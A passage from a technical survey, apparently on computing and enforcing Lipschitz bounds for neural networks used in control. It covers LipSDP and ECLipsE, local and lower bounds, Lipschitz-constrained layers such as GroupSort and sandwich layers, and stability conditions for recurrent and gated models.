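In the example, δv₁ = δv₂, which forces δh₁ = δh₂ and gives a bound of 0. This is correct for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). But the matrix for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is identical, so the method also gives a bound of 0 for that function, even though it rises from 0 to 1. The versions with one multiplier per neuron (LipSDP-Neuron) or one per layer (LipSDP-Layer) don't have this fault, so anyone who receives a LipSDP certificate should ask which version produced it.

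For a deep network, the sum runs over the neurons of every layer and the matrix gains a block per layer. Solving time grows quickly with the number of neurons. On a 9-core machine, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which reintroduces the looseness of the product bound at every cut.

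### What the hardness result rules out

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

The theorem concerns exact values and worst-case networks. It is still possible to prove a good upper bound for a particular network, or to compute the exact constant of a small one. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact constants for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. When the set of active neurons is fixed, a ReLU network is linear and its constant is a single spectral norm. The algorithm divides the input space according to which neurons are on, computes bounds for each part, and discards parts that can't contain the maximum. For the two-neuron network, it would split the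 line at x = 0 and find a slope of 0 on both sides, giving the exact constant of 0. If it stops early, its upper bound is still valid. Exact computation can still be hard because the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, reports that even approximating the constant is hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, meaning that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that the hypothesis is false, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The approximation result is still a valid implication, but because its premise is false, it no longer shows that approximation is hard. The NP-hardness of computing the constant exactly doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

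### Larger networks

Most later work tries to reduce LipSDP's computational demands. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the large LMI into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several newer methods. One of them, EP-LipSDP, rewrites the problem so that gradient-type methods can solve it with much less memory and still reach LipSDP's optimum.

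The ECLipsE family works through the network one layer at a time. After each layer it stores a single matrix M for which

δhᵀ·M·δh ≤ ‖δx‖²

M describes an ellipsoid containing every hidden difference that an input difference of length 1 can produce. The multipliers of the next layer turn this ellipsoid into the next one, and the final weight matrix turns the last ellipsoid into a bound on the Lipschitz constant. ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers with a small semidefinite program that also takes the following weight matrix into account, while ECLipsE-Fast uses a formula that ignores that matrix. For the two-neuron network, the semidefinite program gives a bound of 1 and the formula gives √2 ≈ 1.41.

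Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extended the family to bounds that hold only near a chosen input. They compared many methods on random networks, mostly on a 12-core laptop. These are their results for a ReLU network with 25 layers of 60 neurons:

| Method | Where the bound holds | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | All inputs | 106,596 | Negligible |
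| ECLipsE-Fast | All inputs | 270 | 0.05 s |
| ECLipsE | All inputs | 34 | 44 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | All inputs | 31 | 186 s |
| LipSDP-Neuron | All inputs | 7.9 | 417 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, formula | Ball of radius 1 | 206 | 0.3 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, one multiplier per layer | Ball of radius 1 | 27 | 34 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, one multiplier per neuron | Ball of radius 1 | 0.002 | 36 s |

Xu and Sivaranjani describe LipSDP's running time as exponential in depth, but their own timings for this width look closer to cubic, with 3.8 seconds for 5 layers and 417 seconds for 25. Even cubic growth is a problem for deep networks. At 60 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE took about nine minutes to prove a bound of 12,600, while ECLipsE-Fast took 0.3 seconds to prove one of 2.4 million. According to Wang and colleagues, newer formula-based variants such as ECLipsE-Shift often give tighter bounds than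 ECLipsE-Fast in a similar time.

Models used in control are often much smaller than this. The robot network above has three layers, and LipSDP-Neuron is usually practical to run at that size, so there is little reason to use a faster but looser method unless the bound has to be recomputed often.

### Bounds on an operating region

A controller that keeps the plant within known limits needs a Lipschitz bound only within those limits. Local methods therefore narrow the slope range of each neuron. For network inputs in a ball of radius r around c, the input to neuron i stays within Lᵢ·r of its value at c, where Lᵢ bounds its sensitivity to the network's input. If that interval doesn't contain 0, a ReLU has a fixed slope of 0 or 1 throughout the ball. For tanh, the interval gives a narrower range of slopes.

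When x ranges from 1 to 3 in the two-neuron network, both neurons stay active, both slopes are exactly 1, and the bound drops from 1 to the true value of 0. If the range includes 0, the bound stays at 1. The biases now matter because they help determine the value at the centre, information that LipSDP doesn't use.

The improvement from using a local bound depends heavily on the radius. For a network with 5 layers of 128 neurons and a product bound of 67, Xu and Sivaranjani proved local bounds of 12.2 at radius 5, 9.2 at radius 1, 1.6 at radius 1/5 and 0.235 at radius 1/625. The last figure equals the norm of the gradient at the centre, so no valid bound could be lower. With 30 layers, the bound was 938,000 at radius 1 but 0.009 at radius 1/25.

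For a convex operating region, one can get a valid Lipschitz bound by covering the region with small balls and taking the largest of their bounds, because the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the covered set. But covering a five-dimensional ball of radius 1 with balls of radius 1/25 takes at least 25⁵ of them, or nearly ten million. If the region is rectangular and each of 12 inputs can vary by ±1, the smallest ball that contains it has radius √12 ≈ 3.5, so a bound computed on a ball of radius 1 doesn't cover the region.

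A local bound can be looser than a global one. In 11 of the 20 smaller networks that Xu and Sivaranjani tested, their most accurate local bound at radius 1 was looser than LipSDP-Neuron's global bound. Choosing multipliers layer by layer can loosen the bound more than the local information tightens it. Both bounds are valid in the ball, so it is sensible to compute both and keep the smaller.

Restricting the direction of the input change can also help. Suppose the one-step map is 0.5x + 3u, with state x and control input u. Its Lipschitz constant in x and u together is about 3.04, even though the map is contracting in x. The contraction argument in the previous section requires separate constants for the state and the input, which come from running the bound twice, once with only the columns of W₀ that multiply the state and once with only those that multiply the input. *AC Power Flow Contingency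 Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses a similar approach for a network that predicts the state of a power grid. It multiplies W₀ by a matrix that picks out the relevant input changes, then bounds the result with a semidefinite program.

### Lower bounds and the gap

Testing pairs of inputs can only bound L from below. The bound is the largest ratio of output difference to input difference found by random sampling, gradient ascent or both, and an untested pair may have a larger ratio.

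Suppose a network on the interval from 0 to 1 is nearly flat except for a bump 0.001 wide, where its slope is 50. If we sample the slope at a thousand random points, the probability that they all miss the bump is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Gradient ascent on the slope doesn't help, because the slope of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece, so its gradient there is zero. Gradient ascent on the ratio of output change to input change between two points works better, but it can still stop at a local maximum. Fazlyab and colleagues similarly object that a published robustness score based on sampled gradients scales well but doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

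The norm of the product of a network's weight matrices, ‖…W₂W₁W₀‖, is not always a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab and colleagues call it the naive lower bound and judge the tightness of their results partly against it. It is the slope the network would have with every ReLU on, which may not happen for any input. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the formula gives 2. Being close to this norm is therefore weaker evidence of tightness than it seems.

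Software gradients can also mislead. Common libraries take the slope of ReLU at exactly 0 to be 0. The function

2·ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at x = −1, so L = 1, but automatic differentiation at x = 0 returns 2. The ratio for two actual inputs, computed accurately, doesn't have this problem.

A lower bound is most useful next to an upper bound. Suppose that, for the residual network whose Lipschitz constant must stay below 0.2, the product gives 1.9, LipSDP-Neuron gives 0.31 and a search finds a pair with a ratio of 0.12. These results neither prove nor refute the requirement, and a tighter method might settle it. If a local bound on the operating region is 0.17, the network passes for that region. If the search instead finds a pair inside the region with a ratio of 0.23, no method can certify the network for that region, and the remaining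 choices are to retrain it with a built-in bound, shrink the region or change the controller.

In the 5-layer network above, the upper bound at radius 1 is 9.2, about 39 times the gradient of 0.235 at the centre. The bound may be loose, or the network may be steeper away from the centre, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. A longer search for steep points takes little compute and can test the second possibility. If the network is small enough, branch and bound can close the gap by lowering the upper bound and raising the lower one.

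A certificate is false if a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant exceeds the claimed upper bound. For example, LipSDP-Network gives an upper bound of 0 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), but between the inputs 0 and 1 the ratio of output change to input change is 1. Searching for such lower bounds is therefore worthwhile even after a proof has succeeded, although it can't replace checks for rounding errors and badly estimated norms.

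## Building feedforward networks that meet a set Lipschitz bound

A network can fail a Lipschitz check done after training, and the engineer must then train again without knowing whether the next network will pass. The engineer can instead choose a bound γ first and build a network that meets it whatever weights training produces. Methods differ in how strictly they enforce the bound and in how close to it the trained network's Lipschitz constant can get. All norms are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

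### Penalties

The mildest method adds a term to the training objective:

average squared error + β · (estimated Lipschitz constant)

The designer chooses the weight β on the Lipschitz penalty in the training loss. The penalty works with any architecture and adds little computation to training, but it doesn't guarantee that the network meets the bound, because training can accept a larger Lipschitz constant in exchange for a smaller error. The constant is also usually estimated from the current batch of training data, so the estimate misses steep places between the data points.

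In *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024) trained penalized networks on a simulated Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, then used LipSDP to compute upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants. The bounds averaged 17.2, compared with 5.3 for ordinary networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights). The researchers chose β for the best test error, so a larger β might have given smaller constants, but the engineer would still have needed a separate certificate.

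### Rescaling the weights

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix V, and the network uses W = V/‖V‖. If the activations have slopes of at most 1 in magnitude, the product bound implies that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Multiplying the output by γ > 0 changes this bound to γ.

Computing ‖V‖ exactly at every training step is slow, so implementations use power iteration. They start with any vector v of length 1 and repeat two steps:

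1. Compute V·v. Its length is the current estimate of ‖V‖.
2. Multiply the result by Vᵀ and rescale it to length 1. This is the new v.

For a matrix with singular values (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions) of 3 and 2, and a v that starts halfway between the two directions, the successive estimates of the norm are 2.55, 2.86, 2.97 and 2.99. They approach 3 from below, so dividing the matrix by an estimate leaves its norm slightly above 1. Stopping at 2.55 would leave a norm of 1.18, and five such layers could have a combined Lipschitz constant of 2.3. The guarantee therefore holds only if someone computes the norms accurately at the end of training and rescales once more.

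Weight projection instead acts after each training step, computing all the singular values of each weight matrix and lowering any above 1 to 1. For singular values of 3 and 0.5, normalization gives 1 and 0.17, while projection gives 1 and 0.5, so projection changes the matrix less. It also takes more computation because it needs a full decomposition of every matrix at every step.

Both methods are simpler with the infinity norm, which defines a vector's size as its largest absolute component. The corresponding matrix norm is the largest row sum of absolute values, which can be computed exactly in one pass over the matrix.

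Rescaled networks often have a Lipschitz constant well below their bound. If each of ten layers shrinks the relevant input change by 10%, the network reaches only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the slope its bound allows. Spectral normalization does not prevent this, because it controls only the largest singular value of each matrix.

### Why a norm-limited ReLU network cannot represent |x|

The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 can't represent it. With one input, one hidden layer and one output, such a network is

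f(x) = Σ bᵢ·ReLU(aᵢx + cᵢ) + d

where the vectors a and b have length at most 1. From far left to far right, its slope changes by Σ bᵢ|aᵢ|, which is at most ‖a‖·‖b‖ ≤ 1. The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the best this network can do is |x|/2 + 1/4, which is wrong by 1/4 at the centre and at both ends. Adding neurons doesn't help.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved a similar result for networks of any depth whose activations act on one neuron at a time, never decrease, and have slopes of at most 1. If every weight matrix in such a network has spectral norm at most 1 and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

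The gradient is a product of weight matrices and activation slopes, none of which can lengthen a vector. The gradient can have length 1 only if none of them shortens it either. But an inactive ReLU sets its component to zero, so every neuron that affects the output has to stay active, which makes the network affine. Anil and colleagues found that norm-limited ReLU networks kept most activations positive during training and lost much of their ability to represent nonlinear functions.

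### Orthogonal weights and sorted activations

Their remedy was an activation called GroupSort, which divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it outputs the larger value of each pair, then the smaller. Sorting only reorders a vector's components, so it preserves the vector's length, but it is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input.

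Two neurons are enough to compute |x|. The first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, sorting turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and an output layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1.

The weights must not waste slope either, so Anil and colleagues make every matrix orthonormal, with all singular values equal to 1. They use Björck's iteration, whose simplest version is

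A ← 1.5·A − 0.5·A·AᵀA

Each iteration changes every singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Values that start between 0 and 1 never pass 1, so stopping early leaves them further below the bound but never above it. About 15 iterations give a close approximation, but running that many at every training step is too slow for wide layers, so Anil and colleagues used two or three during training and at least 15 at the end. The finished network stores the resulting matrices, so it runs as fast as one trained without the iteration.

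Estimating the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions tests how much of its allowed slope a network can use. The distance is the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average values on the two distributions, so a network that uses more of its allowed slope gets closer to it. In these tests, the sorting networks gave tighter estimates than their ReLU counterparts.

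If all the hidden layers are square and orthogonal, and the single output has a weight vector of length 1, the gradient has length exactly 1 at almost every input. The bound is then tight, but the network can't be flat anywhere, which is awkward if the plant's response is flat in places. Tan and Wu (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks*, use a looser version, the SpectralDense layer, which also sorts in pairs but requires only the largest singular value of each weight matrix to be 1. They leave the last weight matrix free, and its spectral norm is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

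### The approximation theorem

A bound would be of little use if the networks that meet it could represent only a few of the functions that meet it. Tan and Wu state a theorem that addresses this. Let f be a real-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz on a closed and bounded set D. For every ε > 0 there is a network g of SpectralDense layers, with every weight matrix (including the last) of spectral norm 1, and a factor c of magnitude at most √2, such that c·g is 1-Lipschitz on D and

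|f(x) − c·g(x)| < ε for every x in D

For an L-Lipschitz target, the bound obtained by multiplying spectral norms can be as large as √2·L, about 41% larger than the target's constant.

The proof relies on a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, under which a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all other 1-Lipschitz functions if it meets two conditions. It must contain a function through any two points that a 1-Lipschitz function could join, and the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Linear functions satisfy the first condition. To satisfy the second, Tan and Wu run two networks side by side and sort their outputs. Stacking the two first-layer matrices can raise the spectral norm to √2, so they shrink that layer and amplify the output to compensate.

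The printed proof has a gap at this point. It combines two networks that have no amplification, but the family also includes networks already amplified by √2. Combining two of those in the same way could require a factor of 2, which the theorem doesn't allow.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, reach a similar conclusion without amplification. Their networks use ReLU in residual layers, which add a correction to their own input:

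x − τ·Wᵀ·ReLU(W·x + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

Every such layer is 1-Lipschitz. A single neuron with W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2 computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. The direct path from input to output therefore removes the obstacle that plain ReLU layers face. Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate any real-valued 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. With norm-limited linear maps between the layers, the result also holds for networks of fixed width and growing depth.

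A model of a plant usually has several outputs. Tan and Wu extend their result by approximating each output separately, but m outputs that are each 1-Lipschitz can have a joint Lipschitz constant as large as √m. For a drone with 12 state components, that is about 3.5. These theorems also guarantee only that a good network exists, and training may not find it.

### The sandwich layer

Limiting every layer separately is stricter than necessary. The ReLU network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, but the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms is 2. With both multipliers and ρ set to 1, LipSDP's quadratic expression becomes −(δh₁ − δh₂ − δx)², which is never positive, so LipSDP proves the exact bound of 1. A method that allowed every network satisfying LipSDP's LMI could therefore represent |x| with ReLU under a bound of 1.

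Engineers first tried to impose the LMI as a constraint during training. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, report that the projections or barrier terms this requires become a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. Some methods fix the multipliers in advance, which makes the condition convex in the weights. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that fixing the multipliers makes the bound more conservative, and that finding them typically requires running LipSDP on an already trained network.

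Wang and Manchester replace the constraint with a direct parameterization, a formula that turns any free numbers into weights that satisfy it. Their sandwich layer puts the activation φ between two matrices:

output = √2·AᵀΨ·φ(√2·Ψ⁻¹B·input + b)

Training adjusts a square matrix X, a matrix Y and two vectors d and b, all without restrictions. The other quantities follow in three steps:

1. Compute Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY.
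2. Compute Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z) and Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹. This is the Cayley transform, and it ensures that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.
3. Let Ψ be the diagonal matrix with entries e^dᵢ, which are always positive.

The layer is 1-Lipschitz for any activation with slopes between 0 and 1. To see why, let δx and δy be the differences between two inputs and between the corresponding outputs, let δh be the difference just after the activation, and write g = BᵀΨ·δh. The slope limits give ‖Ψ·δh‖² ≤ √2·gᵀδx. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

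‖δy‖² = 2‖Ψ·δh‖² − 2‖g‖² ≤ 2√2·gᵀδx − 2‖g‖² = ‖δx‖² − ‖δx − √2·g‖² ≤ ‖δx‖²

One way to obtain |x| is to set X, d and b to zero and Y to (−1, 1)/√2. The formulas then give B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2 and a matrix A with all four entries equal to 1/2. With ReLU, the layer turns x into (|x|, |x|)/√2, and a final linear layer with weights (1, 1)/√2 returns |x|.

For a bound of γ, the network multiplies its input by √γ, passes the result through sandwich layers, and ends with √γ times a matrix of spectral norm at most 1. Wang and Manchester prove that this construction covers exactly the feedforward networks that satisfy the LMI for γ. Individual weight matrices may have spectral norms above 1. In one of their networks, with a guaranteed bound of 1, the product of these norms was 65.9.

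The matrix Ψ lets training rescale individual neurons without affecting the guarantee. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, measured how much rescaling matters for a trained three-layer ReLU network. Rescaling the neurons left the function unchanged and lowered the product of the network's spectral norms from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE took nearly five minutes to prove a bound of 17.9, so rescaling alone closed slightly more than half of the gap between 26.8 and 17.9.

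Rescaling the inputs changes the bound, just as a change of units does. If the software first divides a height by its standard deviation of 0.05 metres, a network with γ = 1 has a bound of 20 per metre. Wei and colleagues include this factor in the bounds they report.

### How close trained networks come to the bound

Wang and Manchester fitted networks to a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1, so any model with limited slope should reach its limit at the jumps. They searched for the steepest slope in each trained network and divided it by the guaranteed bound. The search may miss the steepest point, so the true ratios could be higher.

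The comparison included two other constructions. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale the columns of each weight matrix with a formula that needs little computation and no iteration. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) are residual layers derived from an LMI for one layer at a time. The training times below come from a separate test on 100-class image classification, with about 48 million parameters per network, or 118 million for SLL.

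| Layer | Share used, γ = 1 | Share used, γ = 5 | Share used, γ = 10 | Training time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 77% | 45% | 48% | 73 s |
| Orthogonal | 74% | 73% | 65% | 55 s |
| SLL | 99.9% | 91% | 68% | 121 s |
| Sandwich | 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 78 s |

An orthogonal network that uses only 65% of its bound needs a γ about 1.5 times the plant's constant to fit the steepest part of the plant's response. The controller then has to tolerate this larger γ, because the proof uses γ rather than the network's actual slope. For most control models, which are far smaller than these image networks, the extra training time of sandwich layers is worth accepting.

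*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to residual blocks with several inner layers, whereas SLL allows only one. It factors the LMI's matrix into a triangular matrix, a block-diagonal matrix and the transpose of the triangular matrix. The LMI holds if every diagonal block is positive definite, and this condition gives formulas for the weights, layer by layer. The resulting networks were 3% to 13% more accurate than SLL on 121 classification datasets.

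Kuang and colleagues question whether the LMI is necessary. They keep the product of spectral norms and replace each activation with the pair (cos x, sin x). The slopes of the pair are −sin x and cos x, whose squares sum to 1, so a small change in x keeps its length, much as it does in a sorting network. For most of the bounds they tested, this gave a lower classification loss than sandwich layers, AOL or SLL. Their tests used images, though, so the results don't show how well periodic activations model a physical plant.

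### A test on dynamical systems

Wei and colleagues used sandwich layers to identify three simulated systems from noisy data. The first was a linear oscillator:

dx₁/dt = −0.2x₁ + 2x₂, dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − 0.2x₂

Wei and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories of 12 seconds at 100 samples per second, filtered out some of the noise, and estimated the derivatives numerically. They trained the networks to predict the derivative from the state. The other two tasks were the Van der Pol oscillator and the effect of joint friction on a two-link robot arm. The researchers kept 20% of the data for testing and trained each type of network with four random seeds. The table shows the plants' Lipschitz constants, estimated from the data, and the average bounds proved for the networks.

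| System | Plant's constant | Sandwich network | Penalized network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear oscillator | 2.01 | 2.01 | 14.2 | 18.9 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.65 | 4.02 | 17.2 | 5.3 |
| Arm friction | 0.59 | 2.55 | 10.9 | 15.2 |

The last two columns are LipSDP bounds, which may be loose, but the controller can use only what someone has proved.

The tighter bounds did not reduce accuracy. On the linear oscillator, the mean squared test error was 0.00540 for the sandwich networks and 0.00541 for the ordinary ones. With a quarter of the training data, the errors were 0.00544 and 0.00547, compared with 0.00803 for the penalized networks. Wei and colleagues conclude that their method's advantage grows when data are scarce. The results clearly support this for the comparison with penalized networks, but the difference from ordinary networks is smaller than the variation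 between seeds. The test data also contain noise that no model can predict, which probably hides some real differences. When Wei and colleagues simulated 100 new trajectories and compared them with the true dynamics, the sandwich networks had the smallest error on all three systems.

### When a bound costs accuracy

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* notes that networks built to meet a Lipschitz bound are less expressive, but uses them because the bounds make verification much faster.

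A network cannot fit the plant exactly if γ is below the plant's Lipschitz constant. At a distance of 3 from the origin, the linear oscillator's derivative has length 6.03. A network with γ = 1 that outputs zero at the origin can output at most 3 there, so its error is at least 3.03, however much data it is trained on. Wei and colleagues saw both training and test error rise when they set γ far below the oscillator's constant of 2.01.

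Abrupt effects cause the same problem locally. Suppose the friction in a joint switches from −2 to 2 newton metres as the joint reverses direction. A model with a Lipschitz bound of 20 newton metres per radian per second must spread that switch over at least 0.2 radians per second, so it will be wrong for slow movements.

If γ is at least as large as the plant's Lipschitz constant, the bound excludes only functions that can't match the plant. Schoellig and colleagues list Lipschitz regularity as a kind of prior knowledge that a neural model can include. Such knowledge is most useful when a flexible network would otherwise fit the noise. Tan and Wu added noise to training data from a simulated chemical reactor and trained networks with two layers of 640 neurons. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the SpectralDense network had a test error of 0.000036 and a Lipschitz bound of 1.1. An ordinary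 ReLU network had a test error of 0.0046, more than 100 times as large, and a Lipschitz constant of 245.

That comparison favours the bounded network. The model predicts only 3.6 seconds ahead, so the next state is probably close to the current one, and the true Lipschitz constant is probably close to 1. The ordinary network was also very large for a problem with two states and two inputs, and Tan and Wu mention no regularization for it except early stopping. Wang and Manchester found a more modest benefit in image classification. With a suitable γ, every construction except AOL was more accurate than an unconstrained network, and accuracy fell when γ was too small.

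A bound chosen to suit the controller may be lower than the Lipschitz constant of the true residual. In the earlier example, the loop stayed contracting only if the residual network's constant was below 0.2. If the true residual has a constant of 0.3, a network built with γ = 0.19 meets this condition, but the difference between the network and the true residual has a constant of at least 0.11. The plant still has the slope that the model leaves out, so the controller has to handle it as model error.

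## Building recurrent models that are stable for every input

A Lipschitz bound on each prediction step does not keep a model's output bounded once the model feeds its own state back. For *Learning Deep Input-Output Stable Dynamics*, Kojima and Okamoto trained three neural networks, f, G and h, in the model

dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)·u, with output y = h(x)

The trained model made small errors on an input signal from its training data, but its output grew without bound when it was given a new step input. The suspected cause is that the step had a larger integral than any training input.

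### Projecting onto a bounded energy gain

Their remedy corrects the networks so that the model's energy gain can't exceed a chosen γ. It uses a function V(x) that is zero at the resting state and positive elsewhere, such as ½|x|², and requires that at every x

∇V·f + |Gᵀ∇V|²/(2γ²) + |h|²/2 ≤ 0

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality. The input u does not appear in it, so nobody has to guess which inputs the model will meet. To see why it works, note that V changes at the rate ∇V·f + ∇V·G·u, and that the second term is at most |Gᵀ∇V|²/(2γ²) + γ²|u|²/2. Therefore

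dV/dt ≤ γ²|u|²/2 − |y|²/2

Because V is never negative, integrating over time shows that the output's energy norm is at most γ times the input's, plus a term that depends only on the starting state.

The simplest version of the correction changes only f. Wherever the left side of the inequality has a positive value r, the model subtracts r·∇V/|∇V|² from f, which brings the left side down to zero. Suppose G = 1, h(x) = x, V = x²/2 and γ = 2, and the network has learned f(x) = −0.3x. The left side is then 0.325x², and the correction changes f to −0.625x, which gives the system a gain of 1/0.625 = 1.6. f(x) = −0.5x would have met the limit of 2, but proving this requires a different V, such as V = x². A poorly chosen V therefore changes the model more than the gain limit requires.

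Training includes the correction, so the networks learn to fit the data with it in place. The objective also has two penalty terms. One penalizes uncorrected networks that violate the inequality, because otherwise many different networks give the same corrected model and training drifts among them. The other penalizes γ², which favors the smallest gain that still fits the data.

Kojima and Okamoto tested this on a simulator of blood glucose and insulin. They trained the models on inputs that never exceeded 1, then applied steps of 2 to 10. The ordinary networks' output quickly diverged, while the corrected model's output stayed bounded for every step. The corrected model was also more accurate on normal test signals, with a root-mean-square error of 0.0050 against 0.0103.

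An energy bound alone doesn't limit the output's peak, so it doesn't explain the bounded step responses. The peak is bounded if the output also grows with the state, so that |h(x)|² is at least c·V(x) for some positive c. Then, under a step of height r, V falls whenever it exceeds γ²r²/c, so the state and the output stay bounded. The proof also covers only the differential equation, not a computer's approximation of it. Euler's method with a step of 0.1 turns the stable equation dx/dt = −30x into x⁺ = −2x, which diverges.

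### A condition for simple recurrent networks

An energy gain limits the size of the output, but most of the control methods that use recurrent models need δISS, which limits the difference between two trajectories. For a simple recurrent network,

x⁺ = tanh(A·x + B·u + b)

we can read δISS off the weights. Run two copies of the network. The bias cancels, and tanh can't increase the difference in any component, so each step multiplies the old state difference by at most ‖A‖ and adds at most ‖B‖ times the input difference. If ‖A‖ < 1 and the inputs never differ by more than d,

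|x_a(k) − x_b(k)| ≤ ‖A‖ᵏ · |x_a(0) − x_b(0)| + ‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖) · d

Comparing a single trajectory with zero gives ISS in the same way, except that the bias adds a constant of at most |b|/(1 − ‖A‖) to the bound.

The requirement ‖A‖ < 1 excludes many stable networks. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, replace it with a weaker one. The network is δISS if there is a diagonal matrix P with positive entries for which

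AᵀPA − P is negative definite

This is an LMI in P, so a standard solver can check it. Take the matrix

A = [ 0.7, −0.2 ; −0.9, −0.1 ]

which is close to one of their examples. Its spectral norm is 1.14, so the simple test fails. With the first component weighted three times as heavily as the second, P = diag(3, 1), the distance √(δxᵀPδx) shrinks by at least 9.8% per step. In the terms used earlier, α is 0.902 and K is √3 ≈ 1.73. If ‖B‖ is 0.5, the incremental gain in the peak norm is at most 1.73 × 0.5 / 0.098 ≈ 8.8.

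P has to be diagonal because tanh can shrink one component and leave another unchanged. The expression x₁² + x₂² − 1.8·x₁x₂, which has a cross term, is 0.2 at (1, 1) but 1 at (1, 0), so shrinking the second component from 1 to 0 increases it. Components that only store a past value, without an activation, can have cross terms with each other.

### Autoregressive models

A neural autoregressive model has no hidden state. It predicts the next output from the last N outputs and inputs, which it stacks in a vector r(k):

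y(k+1) = W₀·φ(W·r(k) + W_u·u(k) + b) + b₀

For activations with slopes of at most 1, a published condition for δISS is ‖W₀‖·‖W‖ < 1/√N. The factor √N appears because each output stays in the vector for N steps. If each of the last N outputs is off by at most e, the vector is off by at most √N·e, and the next output by at most ‖W₀‖·‖W‖·√N·e. With N = 10, the condition requires the product of the norms to be below about 0.32.

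D'Amico and colleagues prove that their condition accepts every one-layer model that passes this test, and they give a model that only theirs accepts. It has N = 2 and one neuron, and its product of norms is 0.88, above the limit of 0.71. The reason is easy to find in the weights. The largest entry of W, −1.04, multiplies a past input. Two copies with the same inputs can't differ there, so that weight has no effect on stability, yet it counts towards ‖W‖. For the past outputs alone,

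|δy(k+1)| ≤ 0.629 · (0.270·|δy(k)| + 0.866·|δy(k−1)|)

which is at most 0.71 times the larger of the two previous differences. Anyone who uses the norm test should therefore leave out the columns that multiply past inputs.

### Gated networks

Engineers often prefer recurrent networks with gates, which are layers whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and decide how much of a signal passes. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, analyse one of the smallest. In a minimal gated unit (MGU), the hidden state h follows

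h⁺ = (1 − f)·h + f·g

f = sigmoid(W_f·u + R_f·h + b_f)

g = tanh(W_g·u + R_g·(f·h) + b_g)

where the products with f act on each component separately. Each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate g between −1 and 1, so a state that starts in that range never leaves it, whatever the weights and inputs.

The conditions for ISS and δISS use the infinity norm, the largest row sum of absolute values. They assume that the inputs, after scaling, lie between −1 and 1. The gate then can't exceed some number s below 1, or fall below 1 − s, and the candidate can't exceed some number c below 1. Both limits follow from the weights. The network is ISS if s·‖R_g‖ < 1, and δISS if

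s + s²·‖R_g‖ + ¼·‖R_f‖·(s·‖R_g‖ + c + 1) < 1

The ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. A network with several layers is δISS if every layer passes.

This condition is stricter than its own proof needs. The proof bounds f and 1 − f by s separately, although they add up to 1 and can't both be large. Keeping them together gives

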